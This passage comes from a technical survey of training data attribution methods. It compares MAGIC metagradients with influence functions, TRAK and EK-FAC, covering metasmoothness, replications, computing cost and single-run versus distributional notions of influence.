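One cause is the repeated multiplication in the backward pass. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that derivatives through any long iterative process tend to grow exponentially if the steps typically stretch small differences, and to vanish if they shrink them. In gradient descent with learning rate η, negative curvature and curvature greater than 2/η both stretch differences, so large learning rates can make training unstable. Stretching a small difference by a factor of 1.01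 at each of 4,096 steps would multiply it by about 5 × 10¹⁷, and a factor of 1.03 would produce a number too large for the usual 32-bit format.

A finite metagradient can be just as unhelpful. For example, the function w + 0.01 sin(1000w) rises by about 1 as w goes from 0 to 1, with ripples no more than 0.01 high, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. The exact derivative at w = 1 is therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of reducing w to 0.

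Training runs can behave in a similar way. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) varied a learning rate between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, with all random choices fixed, and the path of training often changed dramatically. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen the same problem in a network with two hidden layers trained for only 50 steps. At high learning rates, the derivative indicated how the loss would respond only if the change was minute. They started from low learning rates and stopped adjusting the settings when the metagradient began to grow.

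Metz and colleagues used a small neural network as the optimiser for training a digit classifier. They plotted the classifier's loss as they varied the optimiser's parameters along one direction. The loss changed smoothly when training took few steps, but with more steps it became jagged in some regions, even though nothing in the process was random. They had chosen this direction from ten candidates to highlight the instability, and many other directions gave flat, smooth curves. The loss was also smooth when averaged over small random changes to the optimiser's parameters.

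These experiments varied the training settings rather than the data weights, but reweighting a few examples also made Schioppa and colleagues' training runs diverge. REPLAY gives the correct slope in such cases, though the slope doesn't help if no straight line fits the response.

### Metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if small changes to the metaparameters change the metagradient only a little. This property limits the error of attribution. Suppose that between ordinary training and a given deletion, the metagradient changes by at most M times the distance the example weights move. Removing m examples moves the weights a distance of √m, so the error of the first-order prediction is at most Mm/2. In the three-step example, M is 0.625 for changes in w₂, so the error on removing the second example is at most 0.3125, and the actual error is 0.25.

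Checking smoothness at every possible set of weights is impossible, so Engstrom and colleagues measure it from three training runs. They train once with the metaparameters at their starting values, once with them moved a small distance h in a random direction, and once with them moved 2h in the same direction. Each consecutive pair of runs gives an estimate of the slope, and the difference between the two slopes, divided by h, measures how quickly the slope is changing. In the three-step example, setting w₂ to 1, 0.9 and 0.8 gives a final θ of 0.875, 0.810 and 0.741. The slope goes from 0.647 to 0.693, a change of 0.46 per unit of weight. This calculation doesn't use metagradients, so errors in computing them can't affect it.

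A raw figure like this depends on the query and is hard to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues therefore use a second version that compares the trained parameters of the three models. Each parameter counts as +1 if it moved in the same direction from the second run to the third as it did from the first to the second, and as −1 if it didn't. The score is the average of these values, weighted by how far each parameter moved between the first run and the third, and its maximum is 1. Suppose a model has three parameters. One rises by 0.2 and then 0.1, another rises by 0.1 both times, and the last falls by 0.1 and then rises by 0.2. Their overall changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1)/0.6, or 0.67.

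This version of the score misses parameters that move a long way and then return to where they started. Such movement is a clear sign of trouble, but the overall change is zero, so it adds nothing to the score. The score also tests only one direction from one starting point. We can use it to compare training recipes, but it can't guarantee that a particular prediction will be accurate.

To find smoother recipes, Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. Their metaparameters were changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Three modifications consistently made training smoother:

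- Making the network wider.
- Placing batch normalisation before each nonlinearity instead of after it. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread across the batch. The nonlinearity is the simple curved or kinked function that each layer applies to its signals.
- Multiplying the network's final outputs by a number less than 1.

Engstrom and colleagues chose these modifications by trial and error. The combinations they plotted reached roughly 90% to 92% accuracy. The most accurate combinations weren't always smooth, but the smoothest were nearly as accurate. They describe the loss of accuracy as minor and suggest that a longer search might avoid it.

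In a practical test of the metasmoothness score, using metagradients to change the training images raised the model's loss more when the training recipe was smoother. This supports using metasmoothness as a guide to whether metagradients can steer training. It is less direct evidence about removing examples, which changes data weights from 1 to 0 instead of making small changes to pixels.

Adam needs its own modification. Its update divides by √v̂, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. When a parameter has received almost no gradient, v̂ is close to zero and a small change in it can produce an enormous metagradient. The constant ε doesn't prevent this because it is outside the square root. The documentation for Optax, a software library of optimisers, describes a second constant for use inside the root, and gives metagradients as an example of a calculation that needs it.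 The last line of the update becomes

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√(v̂ + ε_root) + ε)

Ilyas and Engstrom set ε_root to 10⁻⁶ for one language model and 10⁻⁸ for another. If v̂ is 10⁻¹⁶, the slope of the square root is 50 million without ε_root and about 5,000 when ε_root is 10⁻⁸.

### Explaining an altered training recipe

One objection to these modifications is that a developer can't get a reliable explanation of an existing model's behaviour from MAGIC without changing how the model was trained, and the explanation then describes the new model. The change to Adam, for example, affects training as well as its derivative. If a parameter's gradient stays at 0.0001, ordinary Adam moves the parameter by about the full learning rate at each step. With ε_root at 10⁻⁶, Adam moves it only a tenth as far.

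The image classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom used to test MAGIC was also nonstandard. It was 2.5 times the usual width, and its final outputs were scaled by 0.04, a smaller factor than any in the earlier comparison of recipes. It also combined neighbouring signals with a smooth function instead of taking their maximum.

Ilyas and Engstrom reply that the restriction is unavoidable. If the query changes abruptly as the weights change, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict it well, and nearly all known attribution methods work this way. They add that researchers can often build a smooth counterpart to a non-smooth training procedure, and have done so for language models and several kinds of image model, though finding one can take work.

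The first part of this reply is convincing. MAGIC's competitors can produce scores for a model trained in the ordinary way, but if the model's response to the data is erratic, those scores can't predict how that particular model would have changed. However, this doesn't establish that the smooth counterpart learned from its data in the same way as the original, since two recipes can reach similar accuracy while relying on different examples.

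Engstrom and colleagues offer some evidence that findings from a smooth training recipe apply to models trained with a standard one. Poisoned training images they designed using a smooth recipe also lowered the accuracy of a network trained with a standard recipe, though by less. But a harmful image may work on many networks even if the ranking of ordinary training examples differs between them. Whether the findings transfer matters much less to a developer who hasn't trained the model yet, because they can use a smooth recipe from the start.

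Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest a workaround that leaves the training recipe unchanged. They found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting parameters as the starting point was enough to make the rest of training smooth. The metagradient then covers only the later steps. Examples that appeared only in the opening steps get no score, and those that reappeared get credit only for their later appearances. In the three-step example, starting the calculation after the first update would remove the contribution of 0.125, a fifth of the total.

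The loss could be larger in a real model. In the 410-million-parameter language model that Wang and colleagues studied, influence was highest during roughly the first 2,000 steps, which include the few hundred that this workaround skips. Fine-tuning has a similar limitation because it starts from a pretrained model. In two of their three test settings, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned pretrained language models, so they could use metagradients to attribute behaviour to the fine-tuning examples but not to the pretraining text.

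## Tests of metagradient predictions against retrained models

Ilyas and Engstrom tested how accurate MAGIC's linear predictions are when examples are removed completely. They deleted random parts of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the retrained models differed from the original only because of the missing examples.

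### The MAGIC experiments

The tests covered one image classifier and two language models.

| | CIFAR-10 | Wikitext | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-9 | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Gemma-2B, 2 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Random parameters | Pretrained model | Pretrained model |
| Training examples | 50,000 images | 4,608 passages of 512 tokens | About 270,000 requests with answers |
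| Queries | Loss on 50 test images | Loss on 50 held-out passages | Loss on 32 exam questions |

ResNet-9 trained for 12 epochs, or 600 updates, and OpenAI's GPT-2 trained for four epochs on Wikipedia text. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open-weight model from Google, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The fine-tuning data came from four public collections, although the paper's main text lists only three. The exam questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, and each followed four solved examples.

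In these tests, MAGIC predicted the behaviour of retrained models more accurately than TRAK and EK-FAC. With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's average LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best existing method. On Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. LDS is a rank correlation, so its square gives the share of the variation in the actual ranks that the predicted ranks account for. On CIFAR-10 that share is roughly 92% for MAGIC and 6% for the next-best method.

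MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well. Ilyas and Engstrom plotted the predicted losses against the actual ones for one randomly chosen query in each setting, and MAGIC's predictions were almost exactly right in absolute terms. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them to fit on the same plot. Because the LDS ignores scale, the evidence about size comes from these plots of individual queries and is much more limited than the evidence about ranks.

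The method's predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more training data, and the decline was clear by the time they had removed 20%. They call the method "in some sense optimal among linear predictors" because its predictions are nearly perfect for small deletions and curvature explains the later decline.

That claim holds only near the full dataset. For large deletions, a different straight line might fit better than the tangent at **1**. The 2022 datamodels are additive rules of this kind, fitted by regression on retrained models, so an additive rule might still work at 20% even if the metagradient predicts poorly there. However, those datamodels predicted averages over many runs, which are smoother than the output of a single run.

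### An outside replication

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source attribution library with its own implementation of MAGIC. They used it to repeat the GPT-2 experiment with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The original paper didn't specify a batch size, so they chose 64. They also set Adam's smoothing constant ε_root to 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the original value.

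| Method | Rank correlation (LDS) | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

TrackStar, an influence-function method for very large datasets, compresses gradients to save storage. The 95% confidence interval for MAGIC's LDS was ±0.005, so sampling error can't explain its lead. The high ordinary correlation shows that predicted and actual changes lie close to a straight line, but neither it nor the LDS measures whether the predicted changes are the right size.

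The replication also tested SOURCE, an approximate unrolling method that the original comparison didn't include. SOURCE did better than EK-FAC but much worse than the exact derivative, partly because it estimates an average over different batch orders, while this test used a single order.

### CIFAR-10 against TinyStories

Chen, Ilyas and colleagues published a larger set of measurements in September 2026. To benchmark methods that need less computation, they calculated an exact metagradient for every query and checked the predictions against 300 retrained models at each removal fraction. Their language model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and each of its queries was the loss on the single token after a held-out passage.

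| | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-9, 10 million parameters | GPT-2-style, 92 million parameters |
| Starting point | Random parameters | Pretrained on 896,000 passages |
| Training examples | 50,000 images | 2,048 passages of 512 tokens |
| Updates | 2,000 | 256 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Queries | 500 | 500 |
| Separate runs | 10 | 4 |
| LDS, 1% removed | 0.909 | 0.995 |
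| LDS, 5% removed | 0.778 | 0.996 |

On CIFAR-10, the predicted ranks explain roughly 83% of the variation in actual ranks when 1% of the training examples are removed, and 60% when 5% are removed. On TinyStories, they explain about 99% in both cases, with no sign of the curvature that limits predictions for the image classifier.

The most obvious difference is how much training each model received. The TinyStories model started from a pretrained checkpoint and made 256 updates with a peak learning rate of 0.000005, so fine-tuning probably changed it very little. When a model stays close to its starting point, the gradients hardly depend on which other examples are present, and the combined effect of several examples is close to the sum of their separate effects. The image classifier was trained from scratch in 2,000 updates. Removing 5% of the training data also meant removing 2,500 images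 for the classifier and 102 passages for the TinyStories model.

Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate and the number of remaining updates determine how much error builds up in a first-order prediction. Their method predicted how removing single training examples would affect a small image classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. Because the method approximates the curvature, these figures also reflect error that an exact derivative would avoid.

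The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, however. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a peak rate of 0.0008, 160 times that of the TinyStories run, and still measured an LDS of 0.983. Their run was also short, at about 288 updates. Across these tests, accuracy falls as the number of updates grows:

- 256 updates on TinyStories: 0.995
- about 288 on Wikitext: 0.983
- 600 on CIFAR-10 in the MAGIC paper: 0.96
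- 2,000 on CIFAR-10 in Chen and colleagues' experiments: 0.909

This fits Deng and colleagues' account, but the tests also differ in model, optimiser and starting point. Nobody has changed these one at a time to find out which matters most.

The two CIFAR-10 results are the most comparable, because they share a dataset and a network family. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Ilyas and Engstrom's 0.96 and Chen and colleagues' 0.909, since the standard deviation across Chen and colleagues' ten runs was only about 0.012. The gap also doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of queries. When Chen and colleagues sorted 1,000 test images by the overall size of their metagradients, the quarter with the smallest had an average LDS of 0.88, and the other three quarters averaged 0.92. The remaining explanation is the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom trained for fewer updates and modified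 their network to make training smoother, and either change could account for their higher score.

### What the comparison favours

Testing with a fixed random seed favours MAGIC over TRAK, because TRAK predicts an average over many runs. Even a perfect prediction of that average would miss effects specific to the run being tested, so the choice of test explains some of the gap between TRAK's 0.25 and MAGIC's 0.96.

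Most of the gap probably doesn't come from the choice of target. Even in the TRAK paper's own CIFAR-10 tests, which used the average as the target, TRAK's LDS was 0.355, well below a perfect predictor's score.

It is harder to say how much the choice of target hurts EK-FAC. EK-FAC uses the parameters of the model under study but not the order in which that model saw its training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues criticise traditional attribution methods in general for not rigorously accounting for the different models that the same data can produce.

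The smooth training recipes could also have biased the comparison towards metagradients, since Ilyas and Engstrom chose them to make metagradients work. But influence functions also appear to benefit from smoother training, according to the *Limitations* page of the Bergson library's documentation.

Chen and colleagues removed examples by setting their weights to zero and retraining with everything else unchanged. In a network with batch normalisation, such as their ResNet-9, a zero-weight image adds nothing to the loss but still affects how the network rescales the other images in its batch. The retrained model may therefore differ slightly from one that never received the image.

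The deletions were also random, which keeps their effects small. Chen and colleagues found that the scores for a query average close to zero, so helpful and harmful examples in a random subset largely cancel out. If the 50,000 scores for one CIFAR-10 query followed a bell curve, deleting the 500 most helpful images would have a predicted effect about 60 times as large as the typical effect of deleting 500 at random. Predictions that are accurate for random deletions could be badly wrong for an effect that large.

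All the language-model results so far come from fine-tuning and leave out the pretraining text. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the harder case. They trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 updates. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the running derivative grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 45% of the scores ended up too large for the computer to represent.

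Limiting the size of the running derivative removed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrained models per run, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The limit also meant the scores were no longer exact metagradients. When Lee and colleagues instead attributed four separate 100-step stretches of training in a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The method's success in fine-tuning therefore can't be assumed to extend to a full pretraining run, even for a very small model.

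### From groups to single examples

A user often wants to know about one document, but the LDS tests sums over many. Chen and colleagues prove a result that connects the two. Let aᵢ be the predicted effect of example i and bᵢ its true effect, and suppose that true effects add up exactly. For random subsets S of a fixed size,

correlation of (Σ aᵢ over S) with (Σ bᵢ over S) = correlation of aᵢ with bᵢ

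where the left side is taken over subsets and the right side over individual examples. It holds because, when the subset size is fixed, every example is equally likely to be in S and every pair of examples is equally likely to appear together. The size of the subsets doesn't matter. With three examples, for instance, removing two at random gives sums equal to the total minus the remaining example, and these have the same correlation as the single effects.

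The result applies to ordinary correlation, which is usually close to rank correlation for sums of many scores. A group correlation near 1 is therefore good evidence that the scores are accurate as a whole, though not that any particular score is. If the true effects of examples aren't additive, the group correlation is no longer reliable evidence about the scores of single examples.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deleting single passages from the training data. They trained a pretrained GPT-2 for one epoch of 16 updates on 512 short Wikipedia passages. They then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 held-out passages. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes, averaged over the 64 held-out passages, and the time needed to score all 64.

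| Method | Rank correlation | Seconds for 64 queries |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence | 0.845 | 1,137 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | 1,265 |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 846 |
| EK-FAC, three versions | 0.66–0.70 | 15–171 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 34 |

Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to follow a training run with the AdamW optimiser, and several of them also worked on this comparison. The comparison used only 50 deletions, too few for the method's small lead over MAGIC to mean much.

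MAGIC's scores are clearly informative about single examples, but 0.833 is well below the 0.983 that Quirke and colleagues measured for groups in the same model family. The training runs differed too much to attribute the whole gap to deleting single examples rather than groups. Adam's behaviour early in training may be partly responsible. In the first few updates, Adam divides each gradient by an average computed almost entirely from that gradient, so the size of the update barely depends on the size of the gradient. Removing an example can still flip the update's sign, which a derivative can't predict. In a run of 16 updates, the first few use a large share of the data.

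EK-FAC did far better here than in the group tests. A very short run with a low learning rate leaves the model close to where it started, so ignoring the path of training causes less error. The size of MAGIC's advantage evidently depends on how much training there is to account for.

### Computing cost

One MAGIC query on CIFAR-10 took Ilyas and Engstrom 15 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and required three to five times as much computation as training. They found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, because both do most of their computation before the first query.

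MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. By these figures, TRAK and EK-FAC take between 5 and 25 hours on CIFAR-10, and MAGIC becomes slower than them somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Attributing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with MAGIC would take more than three months on a single A100.

The crossover can come after far fewer queries. In Liu and colleagues' test, MAGIC averaged about 20 seconds per query, while the two fastest versions of EK-FAC scored all 64 queries in 15 and 17 seconds. The slowest version, which came from the same library as the MAGIC code, took 171 seconds, about as long as nine MAGIC queries. The advantage that Ilyas and Engstrom report for a single query therefore depends on the task and on how efficiently the competing method is implemented.

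MAGIC can run out of memory even when its running time is acceptable. Liu and colleagues also tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training all the parameters, and it needed more than the 183 gigabytes available on their GPU. Ilyas and Engstrom were able to run it on the larger Gemma-2B by using LoRA, which greatly reduces the number of trainable parameters involved in the backward pass.

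## One training run or the average over many

MAGIC did so well in tests that held the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. Developers normally let both vary, so the same data can produce different models with different influence scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. The image that came first in one run had a high influence score there and a much lower score in the other run, where it came later.

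*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated runs of a small language model, varying the starting parameters and the data order separately. Data order may have mattered somewhat more than the starting parameters. The kinds of text that contributed most stayed broadly similar across runs, but the ranking of individual passages can change almost completely, as Lee and colleagues found in their arithmetic models.

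### Splitting the prediction error

Suppose a method predicts the value f̂(w) for a query, and the actual value f(w) depends partly on the random choices made in training. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error, averaged over those choices, into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average outcome exactly. The second is the variance of the outcome between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom call it irreducible, because no prediction based on the data alone can lower it.

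An invented example shows how large the second term can be. The table gives the loss on one test image for three training runs, with and without a certain training example.

| Run | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If these runs are equally likely, the best single prediction of the loss without the example is 0.50. Its average squared error is 0.022, none of which is reducible. A prediction of 0.60 adds a reducible error of 0.01, for a total of 0.032.

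Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, gives f(w) a single value for each w. The variance is then zero, so all the remaining error is reducible. For example, a method that accounts for the seed could correctly predict 0.65 for run A. MAGIC performs this single-run attribution, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution.

### What one model owes to an example

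Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a harmful answer needs to know how that model would have differed without a certain document in its training data. A developer choosing data for the next model needs to know how removing the document tends to change the trained model, because the next run will have a new seed. For the example in the table, the investigator's answer is +0.20 if the deployed model came from run A and −0.20 if it came from run B, while the developer's answer is zero.

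Interest in explaining one particular model predates MAGIC. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* criticises earlier methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, for giving the same scores for every model a training procedure produces. It proposes scores for a single run instead.

The investigator's question about a single run is harder than the developer's question about the average, in the sense that a method that answers the first perfectly can also answer the second. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the method's predictions over many seeds gives the average behaviour of the training procedure. But the effect in a single run can't be recovered from the average, because an average effect of zero could come from effects that cancel out, as in the three runs in the table, or from three runs in which the example did nothing.

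This argument is about perfect predictions, and an exact derivative may not predict perfectly. Suppose the query in each run equals w + 0.01 sin(1000w + c), where c is a random phase set by the seed. Averaged over seeds, the query is w, with a slope of 1. The exact slopes of the individual runs also average 1, but they range from −9 to 11, so estimating their average to within about 0.1 would take some 5,000 runs. Averaging metagradients is practical only when training is smooth enough for the individual slopes to be reasonably stable. Even then, ten seeds would take 30 to 50 times the computation of one training run for every query.

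Some users have only the finished model and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, treat attribution in that case as measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each training example. They propose judging these estimates against the results of further training, suitably adjusted and averaged. Further training measures how the model would respond to an example now, which may differ from what it learned from the example during the original run.

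### Influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes

The average leaves out a lot of what happens in the table. Removing the example leaves the average loss at 0.50 but makes its variance 13 times as large. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as the difference between two distributions of outcomes, one from training with the example and the other from training without it. They call this distributional training data attribution and consider three ways to measure the difference:

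- **Mean influence** is the difference between the average outcomes. In the table it is zero.
- **Variance influence** is the increase in variance on removal, here from 0.0017 to 0.0217.
- **Wasserstein influence** measures how far the whole distribution moves. For equal numbers of runs and a one-number query, one sorts each set of outcomes, pairs them in order and takes the root mean square of the gaps. In the table the gaps are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, which gives about 0.11.

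To estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on all the data and use each run's derivative to predict how its own outcome would change. Adding the predicted changes to the actual outcomes gives an approximate sample of outcomes from models trained without the example. Because each run has its own derivative, the predicted distribution can widen or narrow as well as shift.

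They tried this on 50 small networks that predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients. After they removed a random 10% of the training data, the outcomes of retrained models were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one, both in their average and in Wasserstein distance. In an artificial regression task with one input, different training points had the largest mean influence and the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the model's predictions much more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they found images whose removal was predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this. In an earlier version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest using such examples to make training more repeatable.

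They also compared the rankings directly. For this they used 20 random subsets, each leaving out 10% of the data, and retrained 50 models on each subset. The table gives the overlap between the top tenths of two rankings, averaged over queries.

| Data | Mean and Wasserstein | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 47% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 11% |

Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average, so a subset's effect on the mean was almost no help in predicting whether it was among those with the greatest effect on the variance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%.

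When training outcomes are random, there may be no single correct ranking of examples. Panda and colleagues describe two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten. Their average effects are equal. A developer who will train once is more likely to benefit from removing the first, while one who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

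Panda and colleagues measure an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell whether training included it. They argue that because training consists of many similar steps, the test comes to resemble telling apart two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves gives a convenient single score for ranking examples, but curves of equal width can't represent the effect of an example that changes only the variance.

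### Are leave-one-out tests broken or noisy?

Basu and colleagues, among others, found that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of removing one example from a neural network's training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of outcomes very slightly, so comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it mostly measures random differences between training runs.

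If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the difference in averages is as large as the shift even with 200 runs on each side. A test with one run on each side would give almost no information about the shift, however good the attribution method was.

To check this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 500 networks on the concrete data with different seeds, then removed each of four training examples in turn and trained 500 more. The predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated for individual models, but the correlation between their averages over hundreds of seeds approached 0.9. They chose the seeds of the original and retrained models independently, so the result didn't depend on matching the runs.

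This is good evidence that noise can hide a real effect, but it supports influence functions less directly than the conference poster suggests in its summary that they "can do leave-one-out". The predictions came from exact unrolling, not influence functions. The experiment also tested only four removed examples, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 20.

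The noise argument alone also doesn't explain failures in tests that fixed the order of the data, such as Bae and colleagues' 2022 comparisons with retraining from scratch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that training can be so sensitive that removing one example leads to a different minimum even with the same seed, and the resulting difference looks like noise. With a fixed batch size, removing an example can also shift all later examples forward by one place, which changes every subsequent batch. Setting the example's weight to zero avoids this shift.

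When training is short and smooth, fixing the seed can make the effect of a single deletion measurable without the hundreds of repetitions used in the concrete experiment. Liu and colleagues retrained GPT-2 only once for each passage they deleted, and MAGIC still ranked the effects well.

### Why long training leads to the classical formula

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ask what influence functions estimate when a network has many minima. They start from the unrolled derivative. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as the weight of example k falls. Averaged over random batches, one step of SGD changes r to

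(I − ηH) r + (η/n) ∇ℓₖ

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the example's effect at this step. If the parameters settle at a minimum, r stops changing when the two balance, which requires Hr = (1/n)∇ℓₖ. If H has an inverse, this gives r = (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓₖ, the classical influence function for removing the example.

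Their theorem shows that r does approach this value, despite the randomness of the batches, under these assumptions:

- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Step sizes proportional to 1/t meet this condition.
- The gradients and second derivatives of the losses are bounded and don't change abruptly as the parameters move.
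- The parameters and r stay bounded during training.
- Training approaches a local minimum, and paths that follow the gradient downhill from nearby points converge quickly enough. Near a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, r would be expected to diverge.
- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component in perfectly flat directions, and all the other curvatures stay above some positive value.

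If the minimum has flat directions, H has no inverse, so the formula uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the non-zero curvatures. The derivative can have a component in the flat directions that depends on the path of training, and the classical formula omits this component.

The assumption about curvature is easy to satisfy in theory, but nearly flat directions may require an impractical amount of training. Real learning-rate schedules also end after a fixed number of steps, so the sum of the learning rates is finite.

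Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a network that predicts concrete strength and is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They compared the changes that unrolling and influence functions predicted for 103 test points. The correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 0.9 during training and was higher with smaller step sizes. The component in the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. This shows that the two derivatives agree late in training, but it doesn't test whether either one predicts the results of retraining.

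The theorem applies to each run separately. If a run has converged, the classical formula approximates that run's metagradient. The distributional interpretation comes from applying the formula to many trained models and treating the shifted models as a sample of the models that training without the example would produce.

### A second derivation from the Boltzmann distribution

The second derivation doesn't follow a training run at all. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the final parameters come from a Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives the probability of a system's states from their energies. Here the training loss L, averaged over the n examples, takes the place of energy:

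p(θ) ∝ exp(−β [L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ)])

With ε = 0 the distribution describes training on all the data, and with ε = 1/n it describes training without example k. A larger β concentrates more of the probability at the lowest values of the loss. A version of SGD with added random noise converges to this distribution, which is the main reason for using the distribution as a model of ordinary training.

They then look for the best way to shift each trained model, from θ to θ + εr(θ), so that the shifted models match the distribution without the example. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For very large β and small ε, the part of the mismatch that depends on the shift is proportional to the average, over the minima, of

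½ rᵀHr − ∇ℓₖ · r

This is smallest when Hr = ∇ℓₖ, and multiplying the shift by 1/n again gives the classical formula. Influence functions therefore give the best small shift, even when the loss has many equally good minima.

The proof assumes that example k has the same loss at all of these minima. Suppose two minima are equally deep, but the model fits the example well at only one of them. Removing the example makes the other minimum the deeper of the two, and for large enough β almost every run ends there. A small shift within each minimum can't represent that change. This matters for neural networks because retraining may well end in a different minimum, as the large warm-start gaps in Bae and colleagues' 2022 experiments suggest.

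### Why metagradients predict retraining better

MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best alternative, even though influence functions and metagradients should agree after long training. One likely reason for the gap is that the models in the MAGIC tests trained only briefly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classical formula would be close to the exact derivative. The rising correlation in the concrete experiment supports this explanation, as does the work of Bae and colleagues, whose SOURCE method had a clearer advantage over influence functions in networks that hadn't converged.

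In the replication on GPT-2, SOURCE, which approximately accounts for finite training, closed less than a fifth of the gap in LDS between EK-FAC and MAGIC. SOURCE also averages over batch orders and relies on EK-FAC's Hessian, so we can't tell from this result which of the possible causes explains the gap.

The evidence that approximate Hessians lower accuracy is direct but comes from very small networks. Hong and colleagues found LDS generally rose as the Hessian became more accurate. EK-FAC can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to rescale its Hessian before the predicted distributions looked reasonable, although rescaling doesn't affect an ordinary LDS.

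But better Hessians wouldn't solve the whole problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored several methods on how well they ranked random subsets by their effect on the variance, using 50 seeds per subset. Only unrolling did well; influence functions did not, even with the full Hessian. Influence functions did find some individual digit images that affected the variance, but that is an easier task. Neither a fixed seed nor an approximate Hessian can explain why they failed to rank the subsets well. The remaining differences include the optimiser and the limited training time, which was 580 updates for the main concrete network.

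The classical formula ignores the optimiser, which may matter a great deal for language models. Deng and colleagues traced errors in other methods to the optimiser, but they didn't analyse the classical formula or MAGIC, so we can't tell from their analysis how much of the gap the optimiser accounts for.

The fixed-seed test could also put influence functions at a disadvantage if they predict average behaviour better than the behaviour of one run. To test this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used EK-FAC to choose 5,000 harmful images to remove. They either chose a separate set for each model from its own scores or averaged the scores and removed the same images for all ten. Retraining with the original seeds improved accuracy in both cases, but the shared set improved it more on average.

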